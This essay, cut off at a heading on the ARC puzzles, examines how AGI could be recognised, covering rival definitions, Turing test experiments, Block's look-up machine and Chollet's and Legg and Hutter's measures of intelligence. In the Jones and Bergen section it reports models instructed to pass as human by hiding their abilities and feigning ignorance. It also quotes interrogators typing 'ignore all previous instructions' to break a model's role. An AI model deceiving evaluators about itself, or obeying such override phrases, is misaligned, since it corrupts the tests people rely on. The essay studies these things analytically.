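# Recognising artificial general intelligence when it first appears: which tests of novel problem-solving would count

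## What is to be recognised: the rival meanings of AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system with the breadth and flexibility of human intelligence, unlike narrow programs such as chess engines and pocket calculators, which surpass people at one kind of task and can do nothing else. Most researchers accept this contrast but disagree about the threshold, and the disagreement now has practical consequences. When the American company OpenAI released its model Astra on 3 September 2026, it said that AGI may have arrived or become imminent, according to Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Regulators, business partners whose contracts depend on the term, and forecasters with bets to settle have to judge such claims, so they need to know what "AGI" means in each claim and what observation would confirm it.

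These systems are mostly large language models. Engineers build one by adjusting billions of numbers in a network until it predicts the next word well across a vast quantity of text. Further training turns the network into a program that answers questions and carries out instructions. After that the numbers normally stay fixed, so the model can use a new fact from a conversation only while the fact remains in its input or in a file of notes.

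Researchers usually measure a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and compare it with a human baseline, which is how a stated group of people performed on the same tasks. A score means little if the training data contained the test problems or close copies of them, which is known as contamination. Careful testers therefore keep a held-out set, problems that neither the public nor the developers see before the test. The model runs inside a harness, the software that passes it observations, stores its notes and may give it tools such as web search. The same model can score very differently in two harnesses, so a result credited to the model may be partly due to the harness.

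### The history of the term

Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, in a paper on nanotechnology and international security that discussed fully automated military production. Around 2002 the researchers Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel revived it, and a small group who thought their field had lost its ambition adopted it. Goertzel told Musser that anyone who talked in the 1990s of building real thinking machines was considered a "nutcase". Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* that the name expressed frustration with projects such as Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, considered the term pejorative because it implied that everyone else's research was frivolous.

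The meaning of AGI has changed since. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and grease a car. Robots continued to struggle with doorknobs and laundry, and Mitchell says common definitions gradually dropped physical tasks and came to cover what a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. Meanwhile, the expected level of ability rose. Goertzel regarded the human level as an arbitrary point on the way to something higher, but Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that many people now use "AGI" to mean a machine above any human. Agüera y Arcas treats generality and level of ability as separate, so that a calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general though barely articulate. In his view, AGI arrived when machines acquired language, as he and Peter Norvig had already argued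 in a 2023 essay.

### Four definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". To apply this definition, a judge needs a list of occupations, a way to weigh them (by total wages, say), and comparisons in which the system does the job without a person steering it. Examination scores do not provide this labour-market evidence. The wording is also open to dispute. "Most" could refer to the number of jobs or to the money paid for them. Physical work is economically valuable, so a system that works only through a screen might fall short however well it writes. The plural "systems" leaves open whether a collection of specialised programs would qualify.

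ARC Prize, a foundation that makes puzzle benchmarks, thinks automation is a useful goal but the wrong measure of intelligence. Its *ARC-AGI Series* describes AGI as "a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans". The idea comes from François Chollet, who in 2019 defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency: how much new skill a system gains across a range of tasks for a given amount of prior knowledge and experience, allowing for how much the tasks differ from anything it has met before. If two players reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after ten rounds and the other after a million, the first is much more intelligent by Chollet's definition. He measures efficiency because developers can "buy" skill with training data, and a high score then reflects their preparation. A suitable test would give people and the machine a problem that neither the system's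 training nor its designers' preparation has covered, and count what each needs in order to learn it. The foundation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), also ties AGI to novel problems for which nobody designed or trained the system.

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) count a system as AGI once it equals or surpasses an educated person in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill in each. They divide cognition into ten broad abilities, including general knowledge, on-the-spot reasoning and long-term memory storage, and test each one separately. The division follows the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists built from about a century of test results. The definition excludes bodily skill. It also excludes economic value, because a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent.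 They call a machine that makes human labour obsolete "Replacement AI" instead. Full marks require mastery in every area tested, which is more than a college degree implies.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, sets the highest bar. He told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI must exhibit "all the cognitive capabilities humans can, and I mean all". The system would have to come up with a breakthrough conjecture, not just solve one, or produce a theory of physics on the scale of general relativity or a new genre of art. It would also have to control a body. When Kantrowitz objected that most people would call such a machine superintelligent, Hassabis answered that individual humans have done all these things. In February 2026, as Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026) reported, he proposed an "Einstein test", which would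 train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see what it can discover. The obvious target is general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. Google DeepMind has itself described AGI more loosely, as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks, according to Fletcher and Khan (2026), in *Pathways to AGI*. Anyone judging a claim of AGI therefore has to ask which threshold is meant, even when the claim comes from a single laboratory.

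A developer might train a system for years on records of office work, until it keeps accounts, drafts contracts, writes software and answers customers better than the people who now hold those jobs, and runs for weeks without supervision while its harness stores its notes. If such work made up most of the economy by value, the system would be AGI by OpenAI's definition. But given a simple game without instructions, the same system might make thousands of fruitless moves because nothing in its training resembles the game, while a person works out the rules in a few minutes. It would then fail ARC Prize's definition. Hendrycks and colleagues would mark it down for memory, since they count external notes as a workaround for a model that cannot itself retain anything new, and Hassabis would want to see it produce a theory of physics. They could all agree on what the system does and still disagree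 on whether it is AGI. Conversely, a machine that has read almost nothing could pick up any game as fast as an adult, and so match human learning efficiency, yet be unable to hold a job.

One difficulty is deciding which humans to compare a machine with. Fletcher and Khan point out that "as capable as humans" could refer to the best human at each task, a person picked at random, an average, or humanity as a whole. Some psychologists doubt that there is a single quantity to compare. Alison Gopnik of the University of California, Berkeley, holds that general intelligence does not exist in people either, because abilities compete. Young children, for example, learn fast and flexibly but plan badly. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) argues that if human-level intelligence is a tangle of related abilities, a machine can have it in one sense and lack it in another. Some claims of AGI can still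 be settled, but a claim that does not define the term has no definite truth value.

### Behaviour and understanding

All four definitions concern what a system can do, and none mentions consciousness. A system could meet any of them while people still disputed whether it understands anything. That dispute intensified in February 2026, after Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in a *Nature* commentary that current language models already have human-level general intelligence.

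They begin with a common informal definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can, and take it to mean breadth across fields together with real strength in each. As Johnson recounts for the University of California, they think general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of everything, a brain-like design, or superiority to humans. It does not require a body either, since Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not reduce his intelligence. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they write that we never look inside other people's heads to verify that they understand. We infer it from conversation and problem-solving, and no single test is definitive. They sort the evidence into a conversational tier, at the level of the Turing test, an expert tier, with gold-medal olympiad results and doctoral-level problems in several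 fields, and a superhuman tier, with revolutionary discoveries. In their view, language models have reached the conversational and expert tiers, which is more than we require of other people before calling them intelligent.

One of their replies conflicts with ARC Prize's definition. They answer the complaint that models need far more examples than a child by saying that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good a player as one who took one year. That is true of chess skill, but Chollet refuses to infer intelligence from skill, and a reader who agrees with him will not accept their conclusion whatever the olympiad results are.

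The philosopher Edward Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, rejects the argument's definition of intelligence. He argues that defining intelligence by "cognitive" tasks is circular if a cognitive task is one that takes intelligence. He also finds the definition too broad, like a definition of gold as a yellowish metal, which would include pyrite. Feser regards mathematics, language and science as effects of intelligence, which he takes to be essentially the ability to form abstract concepts, join them into propositions and reason from one proposition to another. He argues that we cannot distinguish this ability from a clever imitation by behaviour alone. We know that a stage magician only simulates magic because we know he uses sleight of hand. Feser thinks we likewise know that computers only simulate intelligence, because they process symbols by their physical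 form and never by their meaning, and that better training would only make the simulation more convincing.

Behaviourists reply that this standard would also disqualify other people, since we know of their understanding only through what they say and do. Feser's own example supports this reply. A miner who suspects that a sample is pyrite rather than gold can measure its density, but Feser offers no comparable test for intelligence. A commenter on his post asked for a behaviour that requires intelligence and that computers will therefore never show, and his argument does not identify one. It rests on the premise that a process sensitive only to physical form cannot amount to grasping a meaning, which is the point the two sides dispute. His stronger criticism is that the definition lists accomplishments without explaining what intelligence is.

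The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting at Daily Nous, grants that we judge people's intelligence by their behaviour but denies that we can judge machines the same way. A large enough look-up table, with a stored answer for every possible input, would pass any typed test without any intelligence. We credit a person with intelligence partly because we know that the answers came from an unaided human brain, and a rational judge uses all the available information, just as a shopper inspects fruit more closely after learning that someone has been selling imitations. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, goes further, requiring behaviour that a model's known generative mechanism cannot explain. This asks too much, because any machine's behaviour results from its mechanism, so no machine could ever qualify, and a complete neuroscience would disqualify people too. Bergen also says that nobody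 has a detailed account of how language models' abilities emerged.

Testers can use a practical version of Maudlin's point. He calls the impossible size of his table irrelevant, which is right for a conceptual argument, but in practice developers can store or rehearse only the answers they foresaw. How a system reached its answer is therefore part of the evidence, and testers can investigate this by setting problems that nobody could have prepared for.

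### Two errors and three kinds of test

Declaring AGI too early may put a brittle system in charge of work it cannot do, or trigger contractual rights that nobody has earned. Missing its arrival leaves a broadly capable system under rules written for a narrow one. Interested parties have incentives to make either mistake. Hassabis warns against turning AGI into a marketing term, which reflects the temptation to announce it early, while Fletcher and Khan observe that the AGI threshold in the partnership between Microsoft and OpenAI may reward delay and vagueness.

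Which error a test guards against depends on its logic. A test is necessary if every AGI would pass it, so that a failure rules the claim out. It is sufficient if nothing but an AGI could pass, so that success proves the claim. Most tests are neither, and serve as evidence in proportion to how much likelier an AGI is to pass than a lesser system. In the odds form of Bayes' rule,

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | AGI) ÷ P(pass | not AGI).

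Contamination makes a pass weaker evidence of AGI because it raises the chance that a narrow system would pass too. Suppose a judge initially gives a system a 10 per cent chance of being an AGI, or odds of 1 to 9, and that an AGI would pass 90 per cent of the time. If a well-drilled narrow system would pass 60 per cent of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by 1.5 and raises the judge's estimate to about 14 per cent. If secret and truly new problems cut the narrow system's chance to 9 per cent, a pass multiplies the odds by ten and raises the estimate to about 53 per cent.

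Passing a published benchmark is rarely more than a necessary condition for AGI. Fletcher and Khan call benchmarks probably necessary but insufficient. Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat success on a particular dataset the same way, as something an AGI must achieve but which doesn't show mastery of the underlying task. Whether a test is necessary also depends on the definition of AGI. Making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, a test often credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, is a fair requirement if AGI includes physical skill, as it does for Hassabis, but is irrelevant for Hendrycks and colleagues. Stephen Hawking would have failed it because of his paralysis. Failing the Einstein test counts against a machine being AGI by Hassabis's definition, but is almost no evidence either way under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, because nearly every well-educated adult would fail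 it too.

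## Testing by conversation

The oldest proposal for recognising a thinking machine is to hold a typed conversation with it. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) starts from a parlour game. An interrogator sits apart from a man and a woman, knows them only as X and Y, and puts typed questions to both to work out which is the man. The man tries to cause a mistake, while the woman tries to help, probably by telling the truth. Turing then gives the man's part to a machine and asks whether the interrogator will go wrong as often as before. Most later versions leave out the question of sex. The interrogator talks to a person and a machine, both claiming to be the person, and has to decide which one is.

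Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with the imitation game because he saw no useful way to define "think". He argued that if ordinary usage fixes the word's meaning, an opinion poll could answer the question, which he found absurd. He called the question "too meaningless to deserve discussion" and did not claim that his replacement was equivalent to it. The game produces results that anyone can count, and it separates intellectual from physical abilities because typed messages hide the machine's body and voice.

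The game's strength is that the interrogator may ask about anything. Turing's sample questions include a request for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, a chess problem, and the sum of 34957 and 70764. A developer can train a system on the problems in a published benchmark, but nobody can list everything a stranger might type, especially follow-ups to answers the system has not yet given.

Turing shows the value of follow-up questions with an oral examination, which teachers use to find out whether a student understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". In his example, a machine has written a sonnet that compares someone to a summer's day, and the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The machine answers that it wouldn't scan. The examiner suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine objects that nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner points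 out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day. A machine with only a stock of prepared remarks about sonnets could not answer this series of questions.

### Jones and Bergen's experiment

The best-known evidence of a pass comes from Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. In each game, an interrogator exchanged messages on a split screen with a person and a program, and had up to five minutes to decide which was the person. They ran the experiment on 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego, then repeated it on 158 people from Prolific, a website that supplies paid participants. Everyone played eight rounds, four of them as interrogator. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median length of eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

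The programs were three language models (OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B) and ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. ELIZA served as a check on the interrogators. If they could not tell even ELIZA from a person, their failure to spot a better program would mean only that they were guessing.

All three models received a short instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human, along with recent news and details of the experiment. In some games GPT-4.5 and LLaMa were also told to act as an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, mostly replies in fewer than five words, never ends a sentence with a full stop, and doesn't know much about the world or pretend to. Jones and Bergen chose this persona because it had worked best in a trial of five prompts and seven models. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator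 judged the program to be the human.

| Program | Undergraduates | Prolific | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69.2% | 75.5% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45.4% | 64.7% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26.4% | 47.1% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 27.7% | 42.1% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18.3% | 27.4% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 16.7% | 25.4% | 21% |

The combined figures come from the paper's text. Its game counts give slightly different figures, 35 per cent for GPT-4.5 without a persona and 22 per cent for GPT-4o, but the discrepancy between the text and the counts is too small to matter.

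Jones and Bergen count a program as passing if interrogators cannot reliably pick out the person, meaning that they choose the program in a share of games not significantly below 50 per cent. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa both passed with the persona, and neither passed reliably without it. People often mistake a lower figure in Turing's paper for the pass mark. He predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. As *Who are you?* (2026) points out, this was a forecast and not part of his criterion. By that figure, a program need only fool the interrogator in 30 per cent of games, and GPT-4.5 and LLaMa did so overall even without the persona, though not among the undergraduates.

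GPT-4.5's 73 per cent is an odd kind of pass, because interrogators who noticed no difference between the witnesses would have judged it human only about 50 per cent of the time. They did notice a difference but took it for a sign of humanity, so anyone who reversed all their verdicts on this program would have been right 73 per cent of the time. The program's persona, a terse teenager, matched their idea of a person better than the actual people did.

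The interrogators could ask about anything, but they tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games. They made small talk in 61 per cent and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. When they explained a verdict, they most often mentioned the witness's writing style or the flow of the conversation. Jones and Bergen therefore describe the game as a test of humanlikeness, not a direct test of intelligence.

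They deny, however, that a program could pass by superficial tricks alone, because it has to seem more human than the real person beside it. But a person can show little except style in eight short messages, so style can decide the comparison. Even ELIZA won 23 per cent of its games, often because the interrogator thought that no AI would be so rude.

### What the choice of judges, format and questions changes

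Repetitions of the experiment have given mixed results. *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026) uses transcripts from a study that it dates to 2026, but that study is probably the original experiment rather than a repetition, because it had the same design and 284 participants, the sum of the two groups in the 2025 paper. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a model passed in Finnish. The researchers had expected Finnish judges to catch the model more often than Americans did, because models are trained on much less Finnish than English. Jones and Bergen cite two earlier three-party tests in which people identified the machine more than 90 per cent of the time, but note that those tests used older models.

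In a simpler format, the judge talks to one partner, who may be a person or a program. *Who are you?* describes the largest such test, in which more than 1.5 million players held two-minute chats. They identified their partner correctly 68 per cent of the time, but only 60 per cent when the partner was a bot. This format is probably easier for the machine because the judge has no person to compare it with. A judge who believes that nearly all partners are human will also miss most of the bots.

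In the San Diego study, results depended heavily on who was judging. LLaMa with the persona won 65 per cent of its games against Prolific workers but only 45 per cent against undergraduates. Jones and Bergen suggest that the students had an advantage because they could ask each other about campus lunch spots and the latest slang. Judges who said they knew a lot about language models did not do consistently better than others. It is still unclear how a trained examiner would do, and Jones and Bergen propose recruiting experts and paying judges for correct answers.

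Interrogators were most accurate when they made a bizarre remark to see how the witness would react, or typed a command such as "ignore all previous instructions". They were least accurate when they asked about the weather or human experiences. Such a command can make a language model drop its role, which shows what sort of machine is answering but doesn't measure how well it can think.

Jones and Bergen also want longer tests, which they think might be more demanding. Extra length may not help a judge who cannot use it to ask questions. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), participants read finished group discussions, without being able to question anyone, and identified the human ones 61 per cent of the time. Longer discussions were not significantly easier to judge. But an examiner who can ask questions for an hour can return to an earlier answer, change one assumption and see whether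 the rest of the reasoning changes with it.

### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

A much more demanding version has existed since 2002, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Under the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), a committee appoints three judges and three human "foils" who compete against the computer. The judges must not know the foils, even by reputation. Each judge interviews all four candidates by text message for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. The foils and the computer may invent life stories.

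The computer must meet two conditions. At least two of the three judges must take it for a human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must equal or exceed that of at least two of the three foils. The ranking guards against lenient judges who label everyone human. A session consists of at least three trials, but the general rules do not specify how the committee should combine the results. They also do not require the judges to be experts.

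Jones and Bergen's result does not settle the bet, because their interrogators had five minutes in total with two witnesses, while a judge in the bet has two hours with each candidate. The $20,000 stakes go to the winner's charity. In April 2026, a copy of the bet's page, *Bet 1* (2002), still listed it as open. The final session is due in 2029.

When the chatbot Eugene Goostman supposedly passed the Turing test in 2014, Kurzweil found it lacking and did not claim victory, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014). He expected a long period of dubious claims. On the forecasting site Metaculus, Barnett (2020) asked *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* under the terms of the bet. In October 2025, the community put the chance at 85 per cent.

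### Block's look-up machine

The philosopher Ned Block argues that winning the bet would not prove a computer intelligent. His argument is the full version of the look-up table argument that Maudlin used against the *Nature* commentary. Because human judges are fallible, Block first replaces the test in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) with a stricter definition that does not depend on them. He defines conversational intelligence as the capacity to give a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks. He then argues as follows.

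1. English has a finite number of words, and people can type only so many sentences in an hour. The number of possible hour-long typed conversations is therefore finite.
2. A large enough team of programmers could in principle list every conversation in which one party's replies all make sense.
3. A simple machine could store the list. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second sentence. After the interrogator's next remark, it searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and continues in the same way.
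4. This machine would have a sensible reply to anything a judge could type in an hour, so it would meet the definition.
5. But the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster". The programmers thought of all its replies, and it only looks them up.

It follows that a capacity for sensible conversation is not sufficient for intelligence, and that how a system produces its replies matters too. Block supports the fifth premise with the case of a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. His play is brilliant, but it is no evidence of his own ability. A later article, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes what follows from the machine example. It attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes, so a behaviourist could agree that the machine is stupid.

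The most common reply to Block is that nobody could build such a machine. He gives the calculation himself. Suppose that 10^15 sentences of twenty words make sense, and that an hour's conversation needs a hundred of them. The number of conversations is then

(10^15)^100 = 10^1500,

which is far more than the number of particles in the universe. Like Maudlin, Block considers the size irrelevant, because a merely conceivable counterexample is enough to refute a definition.

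The common reply still supports using the test as evidence, because a system of realistic size that answers freely chosen questions for hours must work out most of its answers by some method more general than retrieval. The reply does not rule out a partial table. Block observes that people misread sentences, get bored and wander off the subject, so an imitation of them need not be perfect. He suggests a hybrid machine that combines a modest store of conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. ELIZA picks out a keyword such as "father" and asks what else comes to mind about the user's father. When it finds no keyword, it returns to something the user mentioned earlier.

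Short, predictable conversations favour such a hybrid. If a chat has eight remarks, each drawn from ten thousand common ones, there are 10^32 possible chats, too many to store. But if most judges ask about jobs, hobbies and the weather, a designer can prepare the machine for those subjects and have it change the topic when anything else comes up. Language models can adapt familiar answers from the enormous amount of human talk they were trained on, though they do not store conversations in a table like Block's. Block allows that a machine built with general methods of learning and problem-solving would have an intelligence of its own, even though people designed it. A judge therefore needs questions that a machine can answer with such methods but not by recall.

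### How a general intelligence could fail

A system that deserves to pass the imitation game can also fail it. Turing acknowledged that a man pretending to be a machine would give himself away at once by slow and inaccurate arithmetic, and that a machine might think very differently from us. He called this objection "a very strong one", but answered that it need not trouble us if some machine does play the game well. His answer treats passing the test as a sufficient condition for thinking, but not a necessary one.

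To pass, a machine has to hide some of its abilities. Turing expected it to make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic. Jones and Bergen delayed every reply by about 0.3 seconds per character to imitate typing, and added time for reading and thinking. They found that a witness's ignorance was among the most reliable clues that the witness was human. GPT-4.5's share of wins rose from 36 to 73 per cent when it was given a persona, which added no new skill, only instructions to write less and appear to know less.

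A system can also fail because it is honest. Interrogators asked witnesses outright whether they were human in 19 per cent of games. If a developer has trained its system never to deny being an AI, the system loses every game in which the judge asks, whatever its other abilities. An AGI trained this way would almost certainly fail, so by Bayes' rule its failure gives the judge no reason to think it less likely to be an AGI. Lack of a body can also give a machine away. *Cultural Competence in Context* mentions a test among rock climbers in which the model knew the facts and the slang but could not talk convincingly about the physical side of climbing. That failure matters mainly if the definition of AGI includes bodily skill.

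### What a judge should ask

A judge who wants to test problem-solving can drop the requirement that the machine pass as human, and let it answer quickly, show unusual knowledge and say that it is a machine. The AI researcher Andrew Ng has gone further and proposed a variant in which the judge sets work tasks. For a test limited to conversation, the best model is Turing's oral examination. The judge invents a situation, asks for a checkable conclusion, and then changes a rule. Several people should answer the same questions as a human baseline. Someone who does not know which answers came from the machine should mark them all against a key written beforehand, so that a fluent style earns no marks.

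The judge might describe a village where people pay with stones. A stone loses half its value whenever it passes between unrelated people, but keeps its value between siblings. The judge asks how the villagers will change the way they pay each other. A good answer is that they will avoid moving stones between families, for example by cancelling debts against one another or by trading written claims to a stone that stays where it is. Economists have written about money that loses value over time, so a well-read system may recognise the theme. The judge therefore reverses the rule, so that a stone doubles in value whenever it passes between unrelated people, and asks what will go wrong. The system should answer that any two unrelated villagers can pass a stone back and forth, multiplying its value by 1,024 in ten passes, until prices in stones become meaningless. A system that still recommends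 written claims has not taken the new rule into account.

A second question can test how quickly the system learns. The judge has a secret rule about which word may follow which, and gives three examples: "kettle" may follow "kitchen", "coin" may follow "purse", but "piano" may not follow "drawer". The system proposes further pairs, the judge says whether each is allowed, and the system states the rule when it is sure. The rule is that the second thing must fit inside the first, unless the first is alive, in which case the second must be larger, so "tree" may follow "mouse". The first part is easy to guess from the examples, but a player who proposes only pairs that fit it may never discover the exception. The judge counts the proposals that the system and the human players each make before they state the whole rule, and treats a confident wrong answer as a failure.

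Guess-the-rule games are old, so the format will be familiar to the system and only the rule can be new. The judge should write the rule shortly before the interview and keep it private, because developers may train later systems on any transcript that appears online.

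## Making sure that a problem is new to the system

A judge who writes a question the night before an interview can be sure that no system has trained on that exact question. The system may still have trained on thousands like it, in which case a correct answer is weak evidence of intelligence. The judge needs to know how different the question is from anything the system or its developers have prepared for. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) sets out what this requires, and experience with the puzzles published with it has since shown how hard it is to guarantee that a problem is new to a system.

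Chollet argues that skill at chess is good evidence of intelligence in a person, because nobody is born knowing chess. A person who plays it well must have learnt it with general abilities that would be useful for many other things. Skill at chess is not good evidence of intelligence in the chess computer Deep Blue, because its engineers worked out how a machine could play and built the method in. Neither the machine nor the method was any use beyond chess and similar board games.

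Developers can give a system skill through prior knowledge, as Deep Blue's engineers did, or through training data. Chollet imagines a program that stores situations from a video game in a table, with the right move beside each. In a new situation, the program copies the move from the most similar one in the table. With an unlimited table it would play any video game well, but it would be no better at handling situations unlike those it had stored. The real system OpenAI Five beat top players of the team game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. Once the public could play against it, people who were not champions found strategies within days that beat it reliably. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

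### New to the system or new to its developer

A problem can be new to a program without being new to the person who wrote it. In the 1960s T. G. Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. Evans had worked out the abstract form of these puzzles himself, so the program could solve new ones by applying his method. Chollet credits such a result to the programmer and considers the program no more intelligent than the ink and paper on which someone has written a proof.

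Chollet separates two abilities. System-centric generalisation is the ability to handle situations that the system has not met. Developer-aware generalisation is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met, and Chollet thinks a test of intelligence should measure this. Many tests with unseen material do not. For example, some researchers test game-playing programs on new levels from an automatic level generator. The developers have the generator too, so they can produce as many practice levels as they like.

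Chollet also grades generalisation by how much new situations differ from familiar ones. Local generalisation is the ability to handle new examples of a known task, such as fresh photographs for a program that tells cats from dogs. Broad generalisation is the ability to handle unforeseen situations across a class of related tasks, as a household robot would have to. Extreme generalisation is the ability to handle new kinds of task that share only abstract features with earlier ones, and in 2019 Chollet knew of it only in living things.

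### Chollet's measure

Chollet turns this argument into a formula. With some detail left out, it reads:

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

To put the terms on a common scale, he considers the shortest computer program that could do the task to the required standard. The program's length in bits represents how much there is to know.

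- Skill is the standard that the system has to reach, and value is how much the judge cares about the task.
- Priors are the share of the solution that the system already contains before training.
- Experience is the useful new information that training supplies, again as a share of the solution's length. Information counts again each time the system meets it without absorbing it, so a slow learner can accumulate more than a whole solution's worth.
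- Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that is still missing once one has the system's starting state and the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples. Chollet's wording describes it as the share that these two explain, but his formula measures the share they leave unexplained.

Suppose that two systems, A and B, learn a card game and both reach a skill of 0.8. The solution is 1,000 bits long. Each system starts with 100 of those bits, the practice games supply another 300, and the remaining 600 are in neither, so the player has to work them out. Priors are therefore 0.1 and generalisation difficulty is 0.6 for both systems. A absorbs the practice games in one pass, which gives it an experience of 0.3. B retains nothing until its thirteenth pass through the same games, so its experience is 13 × 0.3 = 3.9. With the value of the task set at 1, the results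 are:

A: 0.8 × 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 1.2

B: 0.8 × 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 3.9) = 0.12

The two systems would have the same score, but A is ten times as intelligent by this measure. If a developer wrote the whole solution into a system C, no part of the solution would be missing, so the generalisation difficulty would be zero, and so would C's intelligence at this task, however well it played. Training data can also reduce the difficulty to zero, if the practice games cover the test so thoroughly that the shortest program that succeeds at them also passes the test.

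Nobody can calculate the measure exactly. Proving that a program is the shortest means ruling out every shorter one, and no general method can tell which of those will eventually produce an answer and which will run for ever. Chollet offers the formula as a guide to designing tests. In practice, he recommends giving the same tasks to systems that start with similar knowledge and seeing which needs less experience to reach a fixed standard. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that such learning is a manifestation of it. This weaker claim is enough for a judge, who needs evidence of intelligence but doesn't have to define it.

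### Universal intelligence and the anytime test

An older measure rewards breadth and makes no deduction for preparation. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected informal definitions of intelligence from psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be any game or problem that receives an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. Their formula for the intelligence Υ of an agent π is

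Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale that never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts for 1/1,024 and one that takes 20 bits for about a millionth. Deep Blue would score very low, because it would earn a high reward only in chess, which is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many.

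The weighting applies Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Legg and Hutter give the example of an intelligence test that asks for the next number after 2, 4, 6, 8. The expected answer is 10, although a complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58. They want a measure that rewards agents, on average, for expecting simple patterns.

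No one can compute Υ, because the sum has infinitely many terms and K is the length of a shortest program, which no general method can find. In 2010 José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed a test that could be run. They called it an anytime intelligence test because the examiner should be able to stop it at any moment and still have an estimate. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes the approach as replacing the infinite sum with a random sample of environments. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe also suggested the score of an agent that acts at random as a natural zero for the scale.

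Legg and Veness built a test of this kind by generating random programs in a language with only a few symbols and using each program as an environment. Short programs turn up more often by chance, so random sampling already gives them more weight. They discarded programs that ran for too long and ran each of the others twice, once with the rewards reversed, so that random play would average zero. The results depend on the programming language, however. If the language makes lists easy to describe, problems about lists will have short programs and dominate the test.

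Critics also question the weighting. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a basis for the formula. Chollet uses points on a line to show how the simplest rule can fail. If −0.75 is labelled "false" and 0.15 "true", one of the simplest rules is that positive numbers are true. That rule fails when the next point, −0.1, is labelled "true". A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right. Chollet argues that preparing for surprises means keeping information that past examples did not require.

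For judging novelty, the larger difference between Legg and Hutter's measure and Chollet's is how they treat preparation. Legg and Hutter discuss Ned Block's look-up machine, which finds its responses in a gigantic table of stored answers. They "simply do not care" whether an agent succeeds this way or by a clever algorithm, and they count it as intelligent if it works in a huge range of environments. Chollet would give the table no credit, since its makers supplied everything in it. A public program that generates test environments also lets developers practise on unlimited samples, so a sampling test like Legg and Veness's needs some other protection against rehearsal.

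### The ARC puzzles

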